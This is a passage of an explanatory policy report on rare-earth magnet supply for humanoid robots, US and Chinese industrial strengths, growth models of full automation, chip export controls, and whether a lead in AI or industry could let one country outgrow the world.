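The suspension doesn't cover the April licences, which matter more for robots. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) confirms that exporters still have to apply case by case for dysprosium and terbium. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told S&P Global (2026) in May that the wording of an American summary of the talks suggested China would keep the licensing system. Licensing can seriously disrupt robot production even if China approves every application,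 because a robot maker that waits three months for magnets can't plan its production.

The controls have also opened a gap between prices inside and outside China. On 17 November, yttrium oxide, a rare-earth compound used in jet engine coatings, cost about $1,650 per kilogram in North America and about $9 in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Yttrium is an extreme case and doesn't go into these magnets, but Argus Media's *Export controls split the heavy rare earths market* describes a similar gap across heavy rare earths.

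### Why new refineries take years

Such prices should attract new producers, but those producers can't start production quickly. Rare earths are chemically so alike that a refinery has to pass the dissolved ore through hundreds of tanks, each of which separates the metals a little further. Other plants then turn the purified oxide into metal and the metal into magnets. Few engineers outside China have experience with any of these steps.

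Iluka, an Australian mining company, decided in 2022 to build a refinery for both light and heavy rare earths at Eneabba in Western Australia, and expected to start it in 2027. Extending an existing plant can be quicker. Lynas, another Australian company, added equipment for heavy rare earths to its refinery in Malaysia and began producing dysprosium and terbium there in 2025. But the refinery produces only small amounts of them, and it needs ore with enough of the heavy elements. According to Alden, Brazil's Serra Verde is the only significant mine outside Asia with such ore.

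Lenders are wary of funding refineries because China could end the shortage at any time by granting more licences. A refinery that looked very profitable at today's prices might then be unable to repay its loans. The US Department of Defense has therefore guaranteed MP Materials, which runs a mine in California, at least $110 per kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. If the market price falls to $80, the government pays the other $30. MP Materials received $8.1 million under this guarantee in the third quarter of 2026.

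The guarantee supports the light rare earths, where the West is already stronger. Refineries outside China produce about 7,800 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium a year, enough for more than 8 million humanoids if none went to other uses. Mines outside China and Myanmar produce about twice that tonnage, so more refining would quickly increase supply. The West needs new mines as well as more refining for dysprosium and terbium.

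### What could replace the magnets

Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they are weaker. Alden estimates that a motor using them has to be about 30% heavier to produce the same turning force. The extra weight is acceptable in a hip but awkward in a finger. Since the hands contain only a small part of a robot's magnets, a manufacturer could save most of the dysprosium by using ferrite in the large joints alone. However, it would have to redesign the robot, and the heavier joints would drain the battery faster.

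Some electric cars use motors with no permanent magnets. These suit robots poorly because a robot often has to hold an arm still, and such a motor needs current the whole time to maintain its magnetic field. But using them in more cars could leave more rare earths for robots. If carmakers cut their use of heavy rare earths by a fifth, they would free enough for about five million humanoids a year.

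A higher gear ratio also saves magnets, because it lets a smaller motor lift the same load. Western humanoids often use high-ratio gearboxes, while Chinese ones tend to have big motors and simple gears, since magnets are cheap in China and precision gears are not. Alden doesn't regard gearboxes as a bottleneck for Western companies. That may be true at present volumes, but Denain and Rivière expect gearboxes to run short before any other part, and saving magnets this way could make that shortage worse.

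### What China still buys from others

Chinese robots rely on foreign chips. For example, the version of Unitree's G1 humanoid that researchers buy contains a small Nvidia computer. Chinese companies make alternatives, and according to the industry report cited by Tao and Zhang, the country can now produce everything from key chips to complete robots. But the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced lithography machines to China, which makes it much harder for Chinese factories to make leading-edge chips in large numbers.

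Chip design software is another weakness for China, which couldn't quickly replace the products of the leading suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. In May 2025, the US government stopped all three from selling the software to China. It lifted the ban in July as part of a deal in which China agreed to speed up export approvals for rare earths, which the US couldn't quickly replace either.

Precision parts give other countries less power over China than magnets give China over them. Japan's Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems are among the leading makers of reducers, and Japan and Germany together have 45% of the world's capacity for both precision bearings and position sensors. Losing these suppliers would hurt Chinese robot makers, especially those that need the highest accuracy. But China has 40% of the capacity for both bearings and sensors, and could probably give robots priority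 over other uses. By contrast, a country that lost access to Chinese magnets would have to compete for the remaining 10% of the world's capacity.

South Korea supplies memory chips and power electronics, and its largest carmaker, Hyundai, owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics. Hyundai said in January 2026 that it planned to have an American factory that can make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. That would be large by today's standards, but AgiBot alone shipped about 8,600 humanoids in the first half of 2026.

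The United States contributes mainly AI models, chip designs and money. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China, according to Stanford University figures cited in the German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World*. These figures leave out state money, which is important in China, and very little of the American total went into factories for robot parts.

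### What the United States and Europe have done

The American government has so far done more about minerals than about robots. Under the July 2025 agreement that set the price guarantee, the Department of Defense also bought shares in MP Materials and backed a new magnet factory, which the company expected to start up in 2028. In February 2026, the government announced a stockpile of critical minerals, with a $10 billion loan from the Export-Import Bank. Stockpiling suits dysprosium because a few hundred tonnes could supply robot makers for years.

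The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for officials to meet robot manufacturers and identify weak points in their supply chain. In September 2025, the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such investigations can lead to tariffs, which would protect new American robot makers from Chinese competition. But American factories import most of their industrial robots, largely from Japan and Europe, so tariffs on all imported robots would also make automation more expensive.

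The European Union's Critical Raw Materials Act sets targets for 2030 of processing 40% of the strategic materials the bloc uses and buying no more than 65% of any of them from a single country outside it. The law also requires governments to decide on permits for the most important processing plants within 15 months. In December 2025, the European Commission promised €3 billion to speed up such projects. Its Apply AI Strategy, from October 2025, lists robotics among the industries where the Commission wants companies to adopt AI faster.

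Most of these measures make it easier to supply parts or do research. They do less to guarantee buyers for the robots, which suppliers say they need before they expand. China has an advantage in demand even without subsidies, because its factories buy nine times as many industrial robots as American factories do.

### Is cheap manual assembly a weak base?

Chen, who found that Unitree assembles its robots mostly by hand, doesn't expect China's lead to last. Chen thinks the robots may be Chinese, but "the robots that make robots will be Western". Unlike Unitree, an American company can't compete without automating. If an industry needs full automation to double every year, the company that has to learn it first may be better placed than the one that now sells the most.

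China's robot statistics give this view some support. Because China has roughly 100 million factory workers, compared with 13 million in the United States, it installed only slightly more industrial robots per thousand workers in 2025, about 3.5 compared with 3. Much of Chinese manufacturing is still manual.

Unitree builds its robots by hand, but that doesn't show that it couldn't automate. Chen points out that humanoids have no settled use yet, so their design changes every year, and an expensive assembly line could be obsolete before it had paid for itself. Workers can switch to building a new model in days. Once the design settles, Unitree could buy automated equipment from the companies that supply its American rivals, or from Chinese ones.

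The factories that supply robot parts are also automating quickly. China's metal and machinery industry, which does the kind of work needed to make gears and bearings, installed 78,700 robots in 2025, 44% more than in 2024 and twice as many as all American industries combined. Chinese companies supplied 85% of the industry's robots in 2024, so China already makes many of the machines that would automate its robot industry.

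Chen's estimates imply that of every $100 Unitree spends making a robot, $8 goes to labour. At American wages, that labour would cost $61, raising the total to about $153. To match Unitree, an American company would have to eliminate about seven eighths of the labour, even before counting the cost of the machines that would replace it. It would also have to get its parts as cheaply as Unitree does, which is unlikely while magnets need an export licence.

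## Would an industrial lead decide a national AI race?

Chinese AI models are a few months behind American ones on public tests, but Chinese factories buy nine times as many robots as American factories do. If industrial output could double every year, a head start of a few months would add about a fifth to output, far too little to make up for a much smaller industrial base. The American position is stronger than this suggests, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for leading-edge chips. A lead of a few months could also become a large lead in capability if software alone set off an intelligence explosion.

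### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries each build an automated industry that starts at the same size and doubles every d years, but one begins h years earlier. By the time the second begins, the first has grown by a factor of 2^(h/d). In Binder's example, output doubles every year and the leader is two years ahead, so it produces four times as much as its rival. If both then grow at the same rate, the ratio stays at four.

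A country that starts with less industry needs a head start just to draw level. If its rival's base is n times as large, the required lead is:

d × log₂(n) years.

The table includes a doubling time of four years because some economists expect slower growth. Coefficient Giving uses an estimate by Korinek and Suh that a fully automated economy would eventually grow by about 18% a year, doubling every 4.2 years.

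| Rival's industrial base | Lead needed if output doubles every year | Every 2 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Four times as large | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Nine times as large | 3.2 years | 6.3 years | 12.7 years |

The last row matches the gap between China and the United States in yearly robot purchases. The gap in total industrial capacity is smaller because American factories produce more per worker, so the first two rows are probably more realistic.

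The leader can also lose its advantage by investing less. In a technical note, Coefficient Giving gives the growth rate under full automation as:

growth = s × q − δ

Here s is the share of output that a country invests, q is the yearly output from each unit of machinery, and δ is the share of machinery that wears out each year. Suppose q is 0.8 and δ is 0.1. A country that invests all its output grows at a rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year. One that invests half grows at 0.3 and takes 2.3 years to double. Halving investment more than halves growth because replacing worn-out machines takes the same share of output either way.

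If the United States starts two years before China from the same base but invests only half its output, American industry will be 1.8 times as large as China's when China starts. If China then invests all its output, it will catch up in a year and a half.

A head start would look less important in the early years than it is. Binder expects the first doubling of today's economy to take four to five years, so a country two years ahead would at first produce only about 36% more than its rival. If the rival went through the same stages two years later, the leader would produce four times as much once both economies were doubling every year.

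### How far behind Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of AI tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

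The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grew to 93 days as Kimi's competitors advanced. Two earlier Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-R1, were 95 and 130 days behind at release. On a different index in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Other measures give a larger gap. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the private results may be closer to how the models perform on new work. American companies may also have stronger unreleased models, as Raschka points out, and Chinese companies may too.

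If a rival's delay in models delayed the start of its industrial explosion by the same amount, a 93-day lead would give the United States 19% more output than an equally large rival if output doubled every year, and 9% more if it doubled every two years. A ten-month lead would give it 78% more and 33% more, respectively. In every case, a rival with twice the industrial base would still produce more than the United States.

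The best Chinese model is open, so the delay for other countries is short too. A German carmaker or a Gulf government could run Kimi K3.1 Pro in its factories without asking an American or Chinese company for access, though it would still need chips.

A three-month delay could matter much more for AI research than for factories. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a three-month delay amounts to a 1.8-fold gap. If the software loop raised growth to a thousandfold a year, the gap would be 5.6-fold. The delay might also grow, because a company that kept its best model for internal research would give followers much less to copy.

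The United States and China may not be trying to win the same race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that it is hard to call AI development a race because the two countries' goals are so different. The discussion contrasts everyday uses of AI in China with an American fixation on AGI. A government that mainly wanted AI for its factories could accept being three months behind if the older model worked well enough.

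### Who gains if AI needs more than software

Forethought connects the balance of power to the loops that drive AI progress. The more physical work an intelligence explosion requires, the more countries it involves:

| What drives AI progress | Who has control | Countries likely to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms | Mainly the United States |
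| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence from chip suppliers | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | All of these, plus owners of mines, construction firms and power plants | The United States and its allies, China, the Gulf states and many others |

If software alone is enough for recursive self-improvement, the country that starts with the most chips and the best algorithms can improve its AI fastest. Most AI computing power is in the United States, and most leading developers are American. Forethought thinks power could become concentrated in a single company if its lead grew large enough. China's robot factories would make little difference in this case, because the race could be decided before anyone had built a new factory.

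If progress also needs better chips, American AI companies depend on firms abroad. An AI in California might design a better lithography machine, but ASML would have to build it in the Netherlands, and TSMC would probably be among the first to use it. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could ask for something in return, such as access to the best models.

If AI progress needs many more chip factories, how fast a country can build them matters most. Forethought expects China and Saudi Arabia to benefit from a strong industrial base and permissive regulation. But the factories would also need the best chip technology. China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it could lead the world in robots and power plants and still have too few advanced chips.

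The leader could also change partway through. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and further progress comes slowly through chips and industry. The United States might win the first stage, but China might then copy the results and expand faster in the second. On Forethought's podcast *ForeCast* (January 2026), Davidson and MacAskill discussed a similar outcome in which authoritarian countries lose the race to AGI but win the one for industrial dominance.

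For China's industrial lead to decide the race, software would have to stall before it gave the United States a decisive advantage, China would have to obtain good enough AI, and American industry would have to expand more slowly than China's. The first condition is very uncertain. The second looks likely if American and Chinese models remain a few months apart. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns American policymakers against planning around the factors behind today's AI lead, because China will use different strengths as the technology changes.

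### Do authoritarian governments build faster?

An authoritarian government can approve a smelter despite local objections and hold down consumption to pay for factories. In Binder's model of the transition, a country that invests 50% of its output instead of 30% completes the first doubling about a year sooner. China has long invested about 40% of its output, roughly twice the American share.

Historical growth figures don't show a general advantage for autocracies. *The Political U* (Campos, 2026) compares about 170 countries between 1960 and 2024. Democracies and autocracies did about equally well, and hybrid regimes, which mix their institutions, did about 20% worse than either. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump’s personalist rule* describes another paper that finds no clear growth penalty for autocracy as a whole but suggests one for personalist regimes, in which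 a single leader dominates. Autocracies' growth record looks good partly because several of today's rich democracies were autocracies when they grew fastest.

These studies cover economies that needed workers, where secure property and freedom to start a business may have helped by encouraging people to work and invent. An industry run by robots might depend more on permits and investment, which could favour governments that can push both through, but there is no historical record of such an industry.

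Democracies can also build quickly when they feel threatened. In the Second World War, American tank production grew much faster than Soviet production, partly because Germany had invaded much of the Soviet Union's industrial territory. The American buildup still shows that a democracy can redirect its industry within a few years if enough people support it.

Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) describes China as an autocracy whose companies compete at the technological frontier and are quickly closing the gap in industrial robotics. NYU DRI's *Made in Democracy* argues that authoritarian rivals are counting on scale, and that democracies could invent better technology and still lose a crisis to a country that can produce more of it. Production capacity would matter most if countries could easily copy each other's AI models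 but not each other's factories.

Full automation could also change governments. Rulers have usually needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given citizens some influence. Binder compares a fully automated country to a petrostate, whose ruler lives on oil revenue and can ignore the population. If robots supplied both the government's income and its army, democracy might be harder to sustain, even in a country that started with an advantage.

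### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Two economies that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size forever. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, considers what would happen if growth sped up as an economy got larger, because more output paid for more robots, AI and research. It uses this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

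Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly size increases growth. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, and k is 0.05. The larger economy begins by growing at 10% a year and the smaller one at 5%:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
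| 8 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 9.9 | 200 | 2.0 | 99% |

The equation makes the larger economy infinite after ten years, so it can describe only part of a real process. Davidson adds that output would have to start doubling every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded with each other and had the same technology, they would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

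Davidson thinks the United States could pass this threshold if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson says a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The American share can't rise eightfold from 25%, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring the share to 73%. The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output. China could also pass the threshold, especially if building superintelligence required a lot of industry.

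A country that stopped trading would lose suppliers it can't quickly replace. Davidson imagines every economy temporarily shrinking to a third of its size, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. At one doubling a year, the leader would regain its old output in about 19 months. But the losses might not be equal. If a country with 60% of world output cut itself off and kept only a third of its output, while the others kept trading among themselves and retained two-thirds of theirs, the leader's share would fall to 43%, and the others could outgrow it. Davidson considers gradual separation more likely, since it would give the leader time to build replacements.

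Allies also have reason to be cautious of each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them, but a small member would probably still want its own chips and factories as insurance.

A lead in output also has to translate into power. Davidson and MacAskill discussed the idea that twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. Countries have historically doubled their output about every 30 years, so twice the output would mean a 30-year lead if the extra output came from better technology. But in Binder's basic model, industry grows by copying existing factories. A country that reached twice its rival's output this way would have twice as many drones, but they could be the same kind as its rival's.

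Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country had 90% of world output when it became possible to capture more of that energy. If each country claimed space in proportion to its output, the leader would keep its 90% share even after other countries had caught up technologically. If the first arrivals could claim everything, even a smaller lead might be enough.

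A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the world. In Davidson's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, while everyone else owns about $400 trillion. Competitors will match its AI in nine months. To catch up in that time, the company would need to double its capital every month. At one doubling a year, it would need almost nine years, giving governments plenty of time to intervene. Davidson later judged the scenario more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first and led to much faster doubling.

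### Copying the leader, or attacking it

Davidson's main reason to doubt that one country could outgrow the world is that followers can copy technology the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. DeepSeek built R1 with training techniques that American companies had developed, and then improved on them. A chart in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model helped others build similar systems because it showed how performance rose when the model used more computing power to answer. Robot designs are also hard to keep secret, since any customer can take a robot apart.

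AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI could tell German workers how to build advanced robots with German machines. The new robots would be in Germany, and if several American companies competed for the contract, the German manufacturer might keep much of the profit. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI. A ban on such sales would cost American companies money and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

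This example suggests that the best models don't automatically bring the most industry. Much of the industrial growth from an American AI lead would happen in other countries unless American companies bought the foreign factories or the US government restricted access to the models.

Rivals may find it harder to copy the leader's advances once AI does the research. A reader who commented on a copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that few people would then know the important secrets, that nobody could place a human spy in a team of AI systems, and that the leader's AI would be better at stopping cyberattacks. The reader thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

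Theft is still a serious risk before that point. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal a leading American company's model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A thief with enough chips to run the weights could cut a year's lead to almost nothing within days, and would still have its own factories. An industrial lead is less exposed to theft, because a steelworks and its workforce can't be copied like files.

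Poorer countries may find it harder to catch up than China did. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation removes the main source of catch-up growth. Until now, a poor country could quickly make its underused workers more productive by importing machines and knowledge. If robots do the work everywhere, cheap workers no longer attract factories. Copying a technology would still help, but the country would need to pay for the robots.

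Davidson sets military attack aside, although it could decide the outcome before economic growth did. If the leader's industry doubled every year while an equal rival's stayed the same size, the leader would take 3.3 years to become ten times as large. The first doubling would probably take longer, so the rival would have several years to notice. It could threaten power plants or data centres, block shipments of magnets, or form an alliance. A rival with nuclear weapons could still do terrible damage with a tenth of the leader's output. The leader could therefore outgrow its rival peacefully only if the rival accepted, for years, that it was going to lose.

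### What chip export controls can do

The United States and its allies have used export controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. Forethought regards these controls as a first step in what a coalition would have to do to outgrow authoritarian countries. It thinks the coalition would most likely do this by extending the controls to restrict access to AGI as well.

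Controls should become more effective as AI takes over research. In Greenblatt's formula for software progress, research compute has an exponent of 0.45. A country with as many human researchers as its rival but a fifth of the chips would therefore progress about half as fast (0.2^0.45 ≈ 0.48). If AI did all the research, the country could also run only a fifth as many AI researchers, and it would progress a fifth as fast. Copying would reduce the gap in both cases, because a follower needs fewer experiments.

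In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after presenting Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Export controls may not have caused this chip shortage, since any company can underestimate demand. Releasing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own chips, which partly solved the problem of serving customers but didn't give Moonshot more chips for its own experiments.

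Export controls on chips would probably do less to stop China from using robots than to hold back its AI research. If matching a brain takes 10^15 operations a second, each robot needs about one Nvidia H100 chip. Ten million robots would then need half as much computing power as all the world's AI chips provided at the end of 2025. If the supply of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would need only about 0.5% of the world's total by the end of 2030, which a country with a small share of the world's chips could supply. But if each robot's AI took a hundred times as much computing power, ten million robots would need half of the 2030 total, and export controls could hold back Chinese industry too.

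China could eventually make its own advanced chips, and its strength in machinery would help. How soon depends mainly on lithography. In Nevin Freeman's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, two members of the AI Futures Project discuss China's difficulty with extreme ultraviolet lithography and a widening gap in computing power. If the gap keeps widening, a country that is three months behind in models today could fall further behind even if its researchers are just as good.

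Controls also invite retaliation, as in the 2025 dispute over rare earths and chip design software. If the United States tried to keep China permanently behind in AI, China could withhold magnets from American robot makers for just as long. The controls therefore work best if the United States can replace Chinese magnets before China can replace foreign chips and lithography machines.

### More time to agree, or more reason to race

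If AI needs years of construction before it can transform industry, governments have those years to negotiate, whereas a software intelligence explosion might leave them only months. In the slower case, they could watch the first automated factories for accidents, test whether companies can control the AI that runs them, and agree on limits before one country is far ahead.

Several people have proposed ways to use the time. In January 2026, Forethought published proposals by MacAskill for a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion and for an international project to develop AGI. Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, has discussed modelling such a project on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first commercial satellite network, so that AGI would be treated as shared infrastructure. The AI Futures Project has a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. It includes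 "mutually assured compute destruction" and American data centres in Mongolia, presumably so that each side could destroy the other's computing power if the agreement broke down.

Industrial agreements would be easier to check than agreements about software, because satellites can photograph a factory while it is being built. Hadshar and Owen Cotton-Barratt have also discussed AI inspectors that could confirm whether a country was complying without revealing its other secrets.

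How much a country could gain by cheating on an agreement to limit industrial expansion depends on how quickly its output can double. Suppose it secretly starts expanding and the others need six months to notice and respond. During the slow first doubling, which might take four and a half years, its output would grow by about 8% in that time. If output doubled every year, it would grow by 41%, and if output doubled every four months, it would reach 2.8 times its original level. An agreement would be much safer to join early, before any country could double production in a year.

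But the early years are also when countries have the most reason to build, because a small head start will grow into a large lead in output, and the factories that make robots could also make drones. Binder points out that even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI.

The same delay can therefore lead to either outcome. A government that expects its rivals to keep an agreement loses little by waiting while growth is slow. A government that expects them to break it will want power plants, chip factories and magnets as soon as possible, and rivals who see the construction will have more reason to do the same. Once a country has automated its weapons factories, it also has to trust that others will stop when it does, because each year it stops alone could halve its industry relative to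 theirs.
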